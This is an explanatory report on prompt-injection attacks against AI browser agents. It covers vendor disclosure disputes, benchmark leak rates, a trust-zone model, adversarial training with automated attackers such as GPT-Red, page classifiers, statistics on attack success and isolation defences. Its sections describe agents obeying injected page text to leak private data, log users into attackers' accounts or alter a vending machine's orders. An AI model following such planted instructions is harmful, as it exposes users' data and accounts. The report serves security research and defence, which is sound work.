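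The study also partially demonstrates forgery, in which one site gets the agent to act on another. Instructions in an embedded frame led Claude for Chrome to insert JavaScript that changed the outer page, which belonged to a different origin. The researchers had switched on the setting that lets the agent act without asking, but it still asked for confirmation, which they had to give. A real attacker would first have needed to get past that confirmation request.

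### The dispute over disclosure

Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft gave what the researchers considered thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, but according to the University of Washington, it declined too. Anthropic did not respond. Mozilla's answer is unclear because the researchers' FAQ lists Firefox both as declining and as not replying.

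OpenAI (2026) later set a similar standard of evidence in the rules for a new bug bounty programme, announced on 25 March. It accepts a report of a third-party injection only if the text reliably hijacks the agent and the result is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Such a rule makes sense because engineers can replay a working attack, fix the cause and check the fix. A report that an agent reads embedded frames describes something many users want, because they expect a summary to cover the whole page. Models also behave unpredictably, and a company that accepted reports of every isolated mistake would have trouble finding the serious ones.

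An attack that succeeds against two in five visitors falls below the threshold, but would still be worthwhile for an attacker. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner reply, in effect, that someone will find the missing injection. Researchers keep finding new ones, and OpenAI itself has acknowledged that injections will remain a problem. If they are right, a browser that relies on the model to keep sites separate has a design flaw even if nobody currently has a working attack.

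Browser engineers already reason this way about ordinary software bugs. According to *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, Chrome's developers expect determined attackers to sometimes take over the process that displays a web page. Site Isolation limits the damage when that happens, and nobody has to demonstrate a new takeover to justify keeping it.

Google's bounty programme offers up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), these include prompt injections that bypass an individual safeguard that should have stopped them. Because Google asks for a demonstration, a report that only lists the preconditions for an attack might not earn a reward.

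OpenAI's rule is sensible for deciding which reports deserve a payment or an urgent patch, but it is a poor test of whether the design is sound, because it treats a boundary as intact until someone produces a reliable attack.

### How often private data crosses between sites

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published measurements from their benchmark, SOPBench. It has ten categories of private website, such as banks, airlines and pharmacies, and five sites where an agent might post or submit text: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages were imitations filled with invented data, so the tests exposed no real person's information.

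In each run, the user first asked the agent to do a task involving personal details on a private site, then moved to one of the other sites and asked for an ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. That page contained an injected instruction to disclose the details from the first site. The attack didn't need an embedded frame or a second open tab, because the details were still in the agent's history.

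Wang and colleagues measured the attack success rate as the share of runs in which the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second site, so partial leaks did not count. They had to operate Atlas and Comet by hand, so they ran each of the 50 site pairs only three times. The table totals those runs for Atlas and for Comet with two of the three models they tried.

| Browser and model | Google Forms | The other four sites | All runs |
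|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 70 of 120 | 99 of 150 (66%) |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 64 of 120 | 92 of 150 (61%) |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 70 of 120 | 100 of 150 (67%) |

Three runs are too few to compare individual pairs of sites, but the totals are high enough to matter. OpenAI had declined the original report about Atlas because it lacked an end-to-end injection, yet Atlas leaked data across origins in about two thirds of these runs. The runs used a later version of the attack on different pages, so they don't prove that the original report met OpenAI's standard, but they do support the researchers' prediction that working injections would follow.

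Google Forms was by far the most dangerous destination. An attacker could own the entire form, but might control only one comment on GitHub or Reddit. Forms are also meant to collect information, so a request for personal details may look less out of place to an agent there than in a discussion thread.

The attacks on Atlas and Comet used hand-written text that the researchers did not refine after seeing the results. They tried refinement on BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, where they could automate the process. With GPT-5.4, hand-written injections on Reddit pages succeeded in about 20% of 1,000 runs. When another model repeatedly revised the text in response to the agent's behaviour, the rate rose to about 54%. The figures for Atlas and Comet may therefore understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

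BrowserOS's instructions to its agent already included a warning about prompt injection. The agent generally leaked less than two older research agents in the comparison, though the warning may not be the only reason, and it still leaked at high rates.

The risk in ordinary use is probably lower than in the benchmark, where the private details had to be in the agent's history when it reached the hostile page. A user who starts a new conversation for each task would often avoid that, unless the browser's long-term memory brought the details back. *SPIDES* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, points out that SOPBench measures only the theft of data between origins. SOPBench does not test attacks that change something on another site, or false information that misleads the agent without giving it an instruction.

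### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested for leaks on clean pages, using only BrowserOS with three models. They embedded a private page, such as an insurance account, in a frame on a public one. The user then asked the agent to do something like summarize the whole page in a text box on the public page. With all three models, the agent copied private data out of the frame in every run.

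The 100% result is less alarming than it looks because the request asked for everything on the page, and the agent supplied it. Sites that hold private data also tend to block this kind of embedding, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted. Still, the result shows that data can leak between origins without a hostile instruction. A user may not know that part of a page comes from another site, and the agent did nothing to keep the two apart.

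The researchers observed no leaks when the agent visited the two sites separately and neither contained an injection. The injected text must therefore have caused the leaks in the main tests, since having private details in the history was not enough to make the agent post them on another site.

### Four trust zones and four ways across

Data can leave a site by other routes. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits described attacks on several agentic browsers and proposed a general model of how they work. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones, areas that should not exchange data without controls:

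- the chat context, which contains the agent's conversation and working state
- third-party servers, mainly those of the company that runs the language model
- browsing origins, each a separate website with its own private data
- the external network, which includes attackers' sites and documents.

The model then names four kinds of violation, according to where the data goes.

| Violation | What happens | Example |
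|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | A document got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Private data from a website enters the chat context | An agent read the user's name on a site where the user was logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a website | An agent silently logged the user in to an account belonging to the attacker |
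| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | An agent sent a detail from the conversation to the attacker's server |

The login example reverses the usual account theft. The attacker logs the victim into the attacker's own account and waits for the victim, who thinks the account is their own, to enter something private.

Most of the serious attacks combine several violations. An injection alone can make the agent give false answers. If the agent can also send outside requests, the attacker may obtain whatever the user has typed in the chat. If it can also read sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can reach data the user never mentioned. Comet's leak of a login code, which began with a Reddit comment, is an example of this last case.

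One of the firm's demonstrations shows why even a perfectly enforced same-origin policy would not prevent every data leak. The researchers sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages. The hostile text and the private messages had the same origin, Instagram. In some cases the agent could also leak the data through Instagram's own chat. The same problem can arise on any site where strangers' text appears beside a user's private information, including Slack and LinkedIn.

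Sending private data to the AI provider also counts as a crossing in this model, even without an attacker. A user may accept this in exchange for the service, but an ordinary browser shows the user a bank page without sending it to a third company.

Trail of Bits did not name the products, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, and it did not publish success rates. Its attacks therefore can't help anyone choose between browsers. The model is more useful to developers, who can use it to check which of the four violations each of an agent's tools permits.

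### Attacks that do not need to fool the model

Lee and colleagues found a weakness outside the language model in two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and in seven Chrome extensions. These products run the agent in a trusted process and display web pages in less trusted ones. The processes have to exchange messages so that the agent can read the page.

The researchers assumed that an attacker had already used a software flaw to take over the process displaying a hostile page. The attacker could then send the agent messages that it accepted as the user's own requests, and could also retrieve stored conversations. All nine products were vulnerable because they did not adequately check where a request came from or who was asking for stored data. In one demonstration, the attack obtained an unpublished paper from the victim's account on a conference website.

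Making the agent better at resisting injected web text would not fix this, because the false request arrives through the channel meant for the user. The attack is harder to carry out than a prompt injection, but Lee and colleagues counted, on average, at least one reported Chrome flaw every two months that would allow such a takeover. Trail of Bits says that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security updates.

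### What a safer browser gives up

To steal private content, an attacker needs the agent to read it and send it somewhere, and the seven products restricted these two abilities differently. Edge with Copilot could read other sites' tabs freely but could not type into a page, which removed the simplest way to send the data out. Firefox allowed neither. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet allowed both, and these four were also the products that could have booked the trip to Lisbon.

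Some restrictions on what agents can read reduced usefulness without adding much security. If an airline's page displays a seat map in a frame from the same origin, the same-origin policy already lets the page read that frame, but Leo, Edge and Firefox would still hide it from the agent. An agent that followed the policy exactly could read the seat map and exclude an advertisement from another origin.

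Google has designed something similar for Chrome, with one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also act. But Parker writes that the first version tracked only the second list. This may be why Gemini could still read frames from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026.

In Atlas, the trade-off between usefulness and security depended largely on whether the user let the agent use existing logins. An agent with those logins could see personalised pages and, in the tests, read masked passwords. Keeping it logged out left less for an attacker to steal but also prevented it from checking the user's booking.

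Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Gifts from Microsoft helped fund their work, and Microsoft's Edge was among the safer products, but the test pages and prompts are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests. The rankings may not last. When the study began, Gemini could read pages in Chrome but could not type into them. Google started to release auto browse in late January, during the tests, and one update gave Chrome the precondition it had lacked for an attack across sites.

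## Training models to resist, filtering attacks, and measuring the result

An attacker can steal data across sites only if the agent obeys text on a hostile page. Browser makers try to prevent this by training the model to ignore such text, filtering content before the model acts on it, and checking the actions the model proposes. In 2026 some companies reported that almost no attacks got through these defences. But the measured success rate of attacks on the same model can range from very low to very high, depending on who attacks it and how many attempts they get.

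### Three layers of defence

Suppose an agent is comparing hotels, and one hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to forward the traveller's latest invoice to a stranger. A content classifier, a model that sorts material into categories such as "safe" and "suspicious", can flag the instruction before the agent acts on it. If the classifier misses it, the agent's own model may still ignore the instruction because of its training. If the model follows the instruction and drafts the email, an action classifier can block the email before it goes out.

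Anthropic described all three layers in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its September 2026 report on how it tested the model. Anthropic's content classifiers, which it calls probes, inspect whatever the agent's tools return, including web pages. A setting called auto mode adds an action classifier. Anthropic reasons that an attacker has to defeat both classifiers independently.

Two classifiers give the most protection when their mistakes are unrelated. If each misses one attack in ten, only one in a hundred then gets past both. If both miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. The action classifier examines different evidence, so it can stop a suspicious payment even if the text that caused it looked harmless. But it can miss harmful actions that look ordinary, such as forwarding an invoice, or paying the wrong account when the user has requested a payment.

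### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model and train it on the results. Anthropic described its version in November 2025. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards the model when it identifies a malicious instruction and refuses to follow it.

Such training needs a supply of attacks that still work. Experts can write them, but slowly. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had built for Atlas, the source of the resignation email discussed earlier. The attacker is itself a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and it works in a loop:

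1. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker studies the record, revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the successful attacks, giving priority to those the current version fails to resist.

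Reinforcement learning suits this work because an attack may require the agent to take many steps, and its success is clear only at the end. OpenAI's attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. It had an advantage over real criminals because it could see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. OpenAI had already given Atlas users a model trained on these attacks, and it also used the findings to improve its monitoring and the agent's standing instructions.

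OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a more powerful successor, trained at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and completing their original tasks. Rewarding task completion matters because a model that refused to do anything would resist attacks but be useless. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6.

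In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product and offer it at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

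In OpenAI's most striking defensive result, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. However, hostile web pages use indirect injection. The model had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure mainly shows that it had learned to resist a familiar attacker, and other attackers may use different methods. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to hide injections in images. The weakness with images matters for browser agents because many of them work from screenshots.

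### Filtering web pages

A content classifier has to catch attacks without blocking too many harmless pages. To test this, Perplexity built BrowseSafe, a benchmark of 14,719 web pages containing either invented injections or harmless content. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that relies mostly on injections from real websites.

The researchers began with about 1.1 million suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models judged that 58,036 of these contained a real attempt to redirect an agent. The researchers rewrote the pages to remove private information and discarded unsuitable ones, which left 32,187 real injections. They then added 6,488 injections from the original BrowseSafe. They paired every attacked page with a clean copy, so a classifier could not score well by recognising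 the kind of website that tends to contain attacks.

The table shows results for HTML pages. Half the test pages contained attacks, so the share of attacks caught can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Classifier | Attacks caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
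| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model that Perplexity trained only to detect attacks in web pages. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. The general models either missed attacks or raised false alarms. Haiku 4.5, for example, caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged two thirds of the clean pages.

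BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on other pages from the same benchmark, while the general models had only a written prompt. The method of collecting pages also favoured classifiers in general. A page entered the collection only if Perplexity's existing classifier or a list of typical phrases had flagged it, and it stayed only if the three language models recognised the attack. The test therefore excluded any injection that escaped all of them.

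#### Why false alarms matter

Even a 1.4% false-alarm rate is high for a browser, because the vast majority of pages are harmless. If one page in 10,000 were hostile, then in a million pages BrowseSafe-Guard would catch 98 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flag about 13,500 clean ones, which is more than 130 false alarms for every attack caught.

Perplexity's data suggest that this happens in practice. Its existing classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of the pages that went into the collection. Even if all 58,036 confirmed injections were among them, the three models did not consider about nine in ten of the flagged pages to be attacks.

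A browser that blocked every flagged page would therefore annoy its users constantly. One less drastic response is to warn the model and let it continue. Anthropic's classifiers work this way in Claude for Chrome, where a detected attack changes how the model behaves. False alarms then disrupt users less, but the defence again depends partly on the model.

#### Different versions of the same page

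A classifier's accuracy also depends on how the browser represents the page. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-alarm rate was 1.4% on HTML, 5.8% on the accessibility tree and 7.4% on Markdown, a simplified text format. A second version, which Perplexity trained for screenshots, wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages.

GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text format. The rate rose to 87.7% when the researchers counted an attack as caught if the model flagged it in any of the three formats. Checking several formats would catch more attacks, but the false alarms from each would also add up.

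#### Recognising an attack but following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged the same page when its only job was to look for attacks. This supports running a separate check before the task begins, even if the checker is no more capable than the agent. It also means a model can score well on detection and still be unsafe to use as an agent.

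### What an attack success rate measures

#### Attempts and scenarios

A rate per attempt is the share of attack attempts that succeed. A rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt succeeds. The rate per attempt is closer to the risk for a user who encounters one hostile page, while the rate per scenario is closer to the chance that an attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed.

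The success rates for single and repeated attacks can differ greatly. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a rate measured for one kind of work may not apply to another.

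#### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays a collection of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, but it shows only whether a defence stops those attacks. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defended system responds.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading fixed tests can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team attacked each defence using a method suited to it and plenty of computing power. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded.

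Two of the defences tried to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that revised the attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. One reason attacks succeed is that an injection can present the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help against such an injection.

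Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. Some of their tests gave the attacker complete access to the model's internal workings, which a criminal attacking a commercial browser would not have. Anthropic also argues that real attackers don't know exactly which system they face and risk detection with each attempt. However, a criminal can install the same browser and practise attacks using their own account, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) describes a tool for security testers that automates this kind of practice inside a live browser.

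Chen and colleagues used 1,024 tasks to test how revising an injection affects its success. They first tried the original injection on each task. If it failed, other models revised it using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total. The rates below are shares of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, attacks that change something |
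|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Scores on the original injections barely predicted which models would prove resistant. Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 had identical scores at first, and Sonnet 5, which turned out to be the most resistant, looked worse than both.

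Some of the increase must come from the extra attempts. If 64 attempts on GPT-5.5 each had an independent 0.49% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 27% of tasks. The actual rate was 65%, which suggests that revising the text made a large difference. A fairer comparison would have repeated the original injection 64 times.

The last column counts only attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than distort the agent's answer. These attacks were harder to carry out and are the most likely to make a user lose money or data. A single overall rate would count a biased hotel recommendation together with a cancelled booking.

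#### With and without safeguards

Developers can test the model alone, which shows what training achieved, or the whole product, including its classifiers. Testing the whole product is closer to what users experience, but the classifiers may hide a weak model until an attacker learns to evade them.

### Anthropic's browser test

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes one of the most detailed public tests of a browser agent. Anthropic prepared 110 scenarios that its models had never seen in training and made sure the agent always encountered the attack. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, 1,100 in total. Ordinary code checked whether the injection had worked. The agents ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can control a browser.

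| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, both classifiers | Scenarios with a success, both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

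The classifiers stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. Because Anthropic switched on the content probes and the action classifier together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Cowork always runs the probes, but a user who has not turned on auto mode has only the probes, and the table has no result for that configuration.

Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to the newer ones. The attacks were therefore good enough to beat a recent model, but nobody had revised them to beat Fable 5.1 or its classifiers, so the zero is a result for fixed attacks.

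#### How a fallback weakened the agent

Most of the attacks that succeeded without safeguards were on an older model, not Fable 5.1. Fable has separate classifiers that look for requests related to hacking or dangerous biology, and when one is triggered, the older model answers instead. This fallback is meant to prevent misuse by the user, but it can also pass a hostile page to a model that is easier to hijack.

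Of the 29 successful attempts, 21 came in sessions that fell back to another model, 20 to Claude Opus 4.8 and one to Claude Opus 5. Sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in only 11% of attempts (about 121), and roughly one in six of those succeeded. Fable 5.1 handled about 924 attempts without a fallback, and eight of those (about 0.9%) succeeded.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers may have diverted some of the most dangerous attacks to it. This makes little difference to users, who have to rely on whichever model answers. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

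### A stronger attacker in the coding test

The same system card shows what can happen when the attacker improves. The AI security testing company Gray Swan has a tool, Shade, that uses search and reinforcement learning to learn how to attack models. For Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then used it to attack the new models 200 times in each scenario. It later built a stronger version by training Shade for longer on more varied attacks.

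| Model, with extended reasoning | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with content probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

These figures are shares of attempts. The share of attacks Opus 5 resisted fell from about 97% to 9% in the same 40 scenarios because the attacker had improved. Even with the content probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

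The fallback mattered even more here than in the browser test. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when the older model responded, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The probes reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but those on Sonnet 5 by only about a fifth. The attacks that could beat Sonnet 5 apparently also tended to evade the probes. This is a reason not to assume that the model and the content filter fail independently.

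The 12.80% success rate comes from a coding test and can't be assumed to hold for Anthropic's browser agent. The attacker had trained on the test scenarios, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive assumption, and a coding agent reads different material from a browser agent. The coding test also used only the content probes, whereas the browser test added the action classifier. Still, the result shows that a low success rate for one attacker may not hold for another, and the browser test had no equivalent of the stronger attacker.

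### What zero successes can prove

If an attack has a small chance of success, a test may simply be too short to see one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the value of *p* at which a run of failures this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

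(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For the 1,100 attempts in the browser test, the limit is about 3/1,100, or 0.27%. If the true rate were higher, the test would probably have produced at least one success.

But ten attempts in the same scenario are not independent, because they share the same page, task and model. If the first attempt fails, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, all ten always have the same result, so the test contains only 110 independent observations. The limit is then about 3/110, or 2.7%, ten times as high.

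Without safeguards, Fable 5.1's failures clustered in a few scenarios. If its 29 failures had been spread at random over the 1,100 attempts, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one, but only ten did. The appropriate limit is therefore somewhere between 0.27% and 2.7%, and the published totals don't show exactly where.

The table applies several rates to a million occasions on which an agent reads a hostile page.

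| Rate | Where it comes from | Successful attacks per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | Upper limit with both classifiers, if attempts are independent | 2,700 |
| 2.7% | Upper limit with both classifiers, if only scenarios are independent | 27,000 |
| 2.64% | Fable 5.1 in the browser test, no safeguards | 26,400 |
| 12.80% | Fable 5.1 in the coding test, stronger attacker, content probes | 128,000 |

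The first two rows are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true number could be zero. But because the limit is 2.7%, the test cannot statistically rule out a rate as high as the one measured without safeguards. The classifiers very probably helped, since they stopped attacks that had worked without them, but 110 scenarios are too few to show that the remaining risk is tiny.

A million encounters is plausible for products with this many potential users, and sending the same email to another inbox costs an attacker almost nothing. Averages may also understate what a careful attacker could do. In the ten scenarios where any attack on the unprotected Fable 5.1 worked, attacks succeeded in 29 of 100 attempts. An attacker who found such a weakness would use that attack repeatedly instead of choosing among all 110 at random.

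The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. If an attacker invents a new kind of attack, the result may not apply, however large the sample.

### Changes since 2025

Tests that compare two systems under the same conditions show clear improvement. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt, except for the Gray Swan benchmark, where it gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

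| Test | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude for Chrome, November 2025, model alone | Sonnet 4.5: 13.8% | Opus 4.5: 8.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude for Chrome, November 2025, Sonnet 4 | Old safeguards: 10.7% | Improved safeguards: 2.0% |
| Anthropic, browser test, September 2026, no safeguards | Fable 5: 6.04% | Fable 5.1: 2.64% |
| OpenAI, GPT-Red's indirect injections, September 2026 | Previous result: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
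| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

In the November 2025 test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and combined techniques already known to work. The original safeguards in Claude for Chrome reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Better filters thus accounted for more of that year's progress than the newer model did. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

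Anthropic's rates of 1.4% in November 2025 and zero in September 2026 cannot be compared directly, because the two tests used different scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts. The second test also did not use attacks that adapted to the model under test.

The last two rows, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), show why an outside test is useful. Astra fails about once in 500 attempts on attacks from OpenAI's own GPT-Red. The Gray Swan benchmark consists of 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions in which people try to hijack agents from several companies. NIST reports that the US government's AI testing centre and its British counterpart helped study the results of one such competition. The 8.5% on this benchmark is higher partly because the test allows 15 attempts, but the attacks also come from people whose methods OpenAI did not control.

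Attack success rates from the same benchmark may not be comparable if its contents have changed. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. When Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card, the benchmark had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. On this enlarged version, the attack success rate was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Because the set of attacks was different, the increase for Opus 5 does not necessarily mean that the model had become weaker.

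Newer models are not always more resistant, as Sonnet 5 did better than the later Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. These results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Sonnet 5's results also differed widely between its developer's test and an outsider's. Attacks succeeded in 2 of Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios, with ten fixed attempts at each and no safeguards. Perplexity's researchers, who work for a competitor, succeeded in 31% of their tasks, with up to 64 attempts that they could revise. Their success rate was 8% when the attack had to change something rather than distort an answer. Neither team tested the other's scenarios, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from revising the attacks.

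## Designs that limit what hostile text can reach

Training and filtering make a model harder to deceive, but how much they help depends on the attacker. Isolation uses ordinary code outside the model to limit what the agent can read, change or send, on the assumption that the model will sometimes be deceived. Wang and colleagues took this approach because none of the five injection detectors they tried on their benchmark's hostile pages had both few misses and few false alarms. One of them, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages, depending on the site.

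Chrome's Site Isolation restricts only the websites' own code, so it does not stop an agent that reads two sites from carrying text between them. Isolating an agent therefore means controlling what it carries from one site to another.

A hotel booking shows how the designs differ. A traveller asks an agent to check a Lisbon hotel's page and book a room for the dates in a message they sent from their webmail account. One of the guest reviews on the page contains an instruction to copy the traveller's latest emails into a public reply. To make the booking, the agent has to take the dates, which are private, from the mail site to the hotel's site. The attack would take other private text along the same route, so a useful design has to allow the first transfer and stop the second.

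### Separating the planner from the reader

The simplest design, which Willison proposed in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, uses two models. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and chooses the actions but never receives untrusted text. The other, the reader, processes the untrusted text but has no tools, so it cannot act.

In the hotel example, the software gives the planner the page with a placeholder in place of each review. To find out whether guests complained about noise, the planner sends the question and the placeholder to the reader. It receives the answer as another placeholder, which it can use in an action without seeing the text behind it. The hostile review may cause the reader to give a false answer, but it cannot make the planner copy any emails, because the planner never reads it.

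This works best when each tool has a fixed purpose, such as sending an email to a named recipient. A browser agent's tools are much less specific. "Click element 39" might book a room or delete an account, and the planner often cannot choose the element until it has seen the page. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls this the web entanglement problem. To find out what a button does, a defence has to read the page, which contains the attacker's text.

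Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) adapts the pattern to web pages. The website's operator marks the text that users wrote, and the software hides it from the planner. The reader can return a number or a choice from a fixed list, but no free text. *SPIDES* reports a test of UCM with five models on MicroNet, a set of 28 imitation websites. None of the 50 attacks that used hostile instructions succeeded. However, an attacker who controls a number the planner uses does not need to write an instruction. In six other scenarios, the attacker supplied false data that the task depended on, and between 43% and 63% of those attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

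The protection also depends on labelling elements correctly. According to Iqbal, a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate against UCM from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% against a prompt-based defence.

### Extending origin rules to the agent

Wang and colleagues built a defence called SOPGuard into the open-source browser BrowserOS. It applies the same-origin policy to the text an agent carries, in three steps:

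1. When the agent reads a page, the software stores the text with a label naming the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary, a model works out which stored pieces it used. The new text receives the origins of all those pieces.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, the software compares the text's origins with the page's. If any of them differ, it stops and asks the user.

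In the hotel example, the dates carry the mail site's label, so SOPGuard shows a pop-up requesting the user's approval before the agent enters them in the booking form. It would also show one before the agent pasted the stolen emails into a reply. Both pop-ups name the same two sites, and the user has to work out which transfer is legitimate.

A model does the second step because a mechanical rule would cause too many false alarms. If the software gave every new sentence the origins of everything the agent had read, after one visit to the mailbox it would flag even a harmless comment about the hotel. The two stronger models assigned origins accurately, averaging at least 0.955 with up to ten origins on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with human labels.

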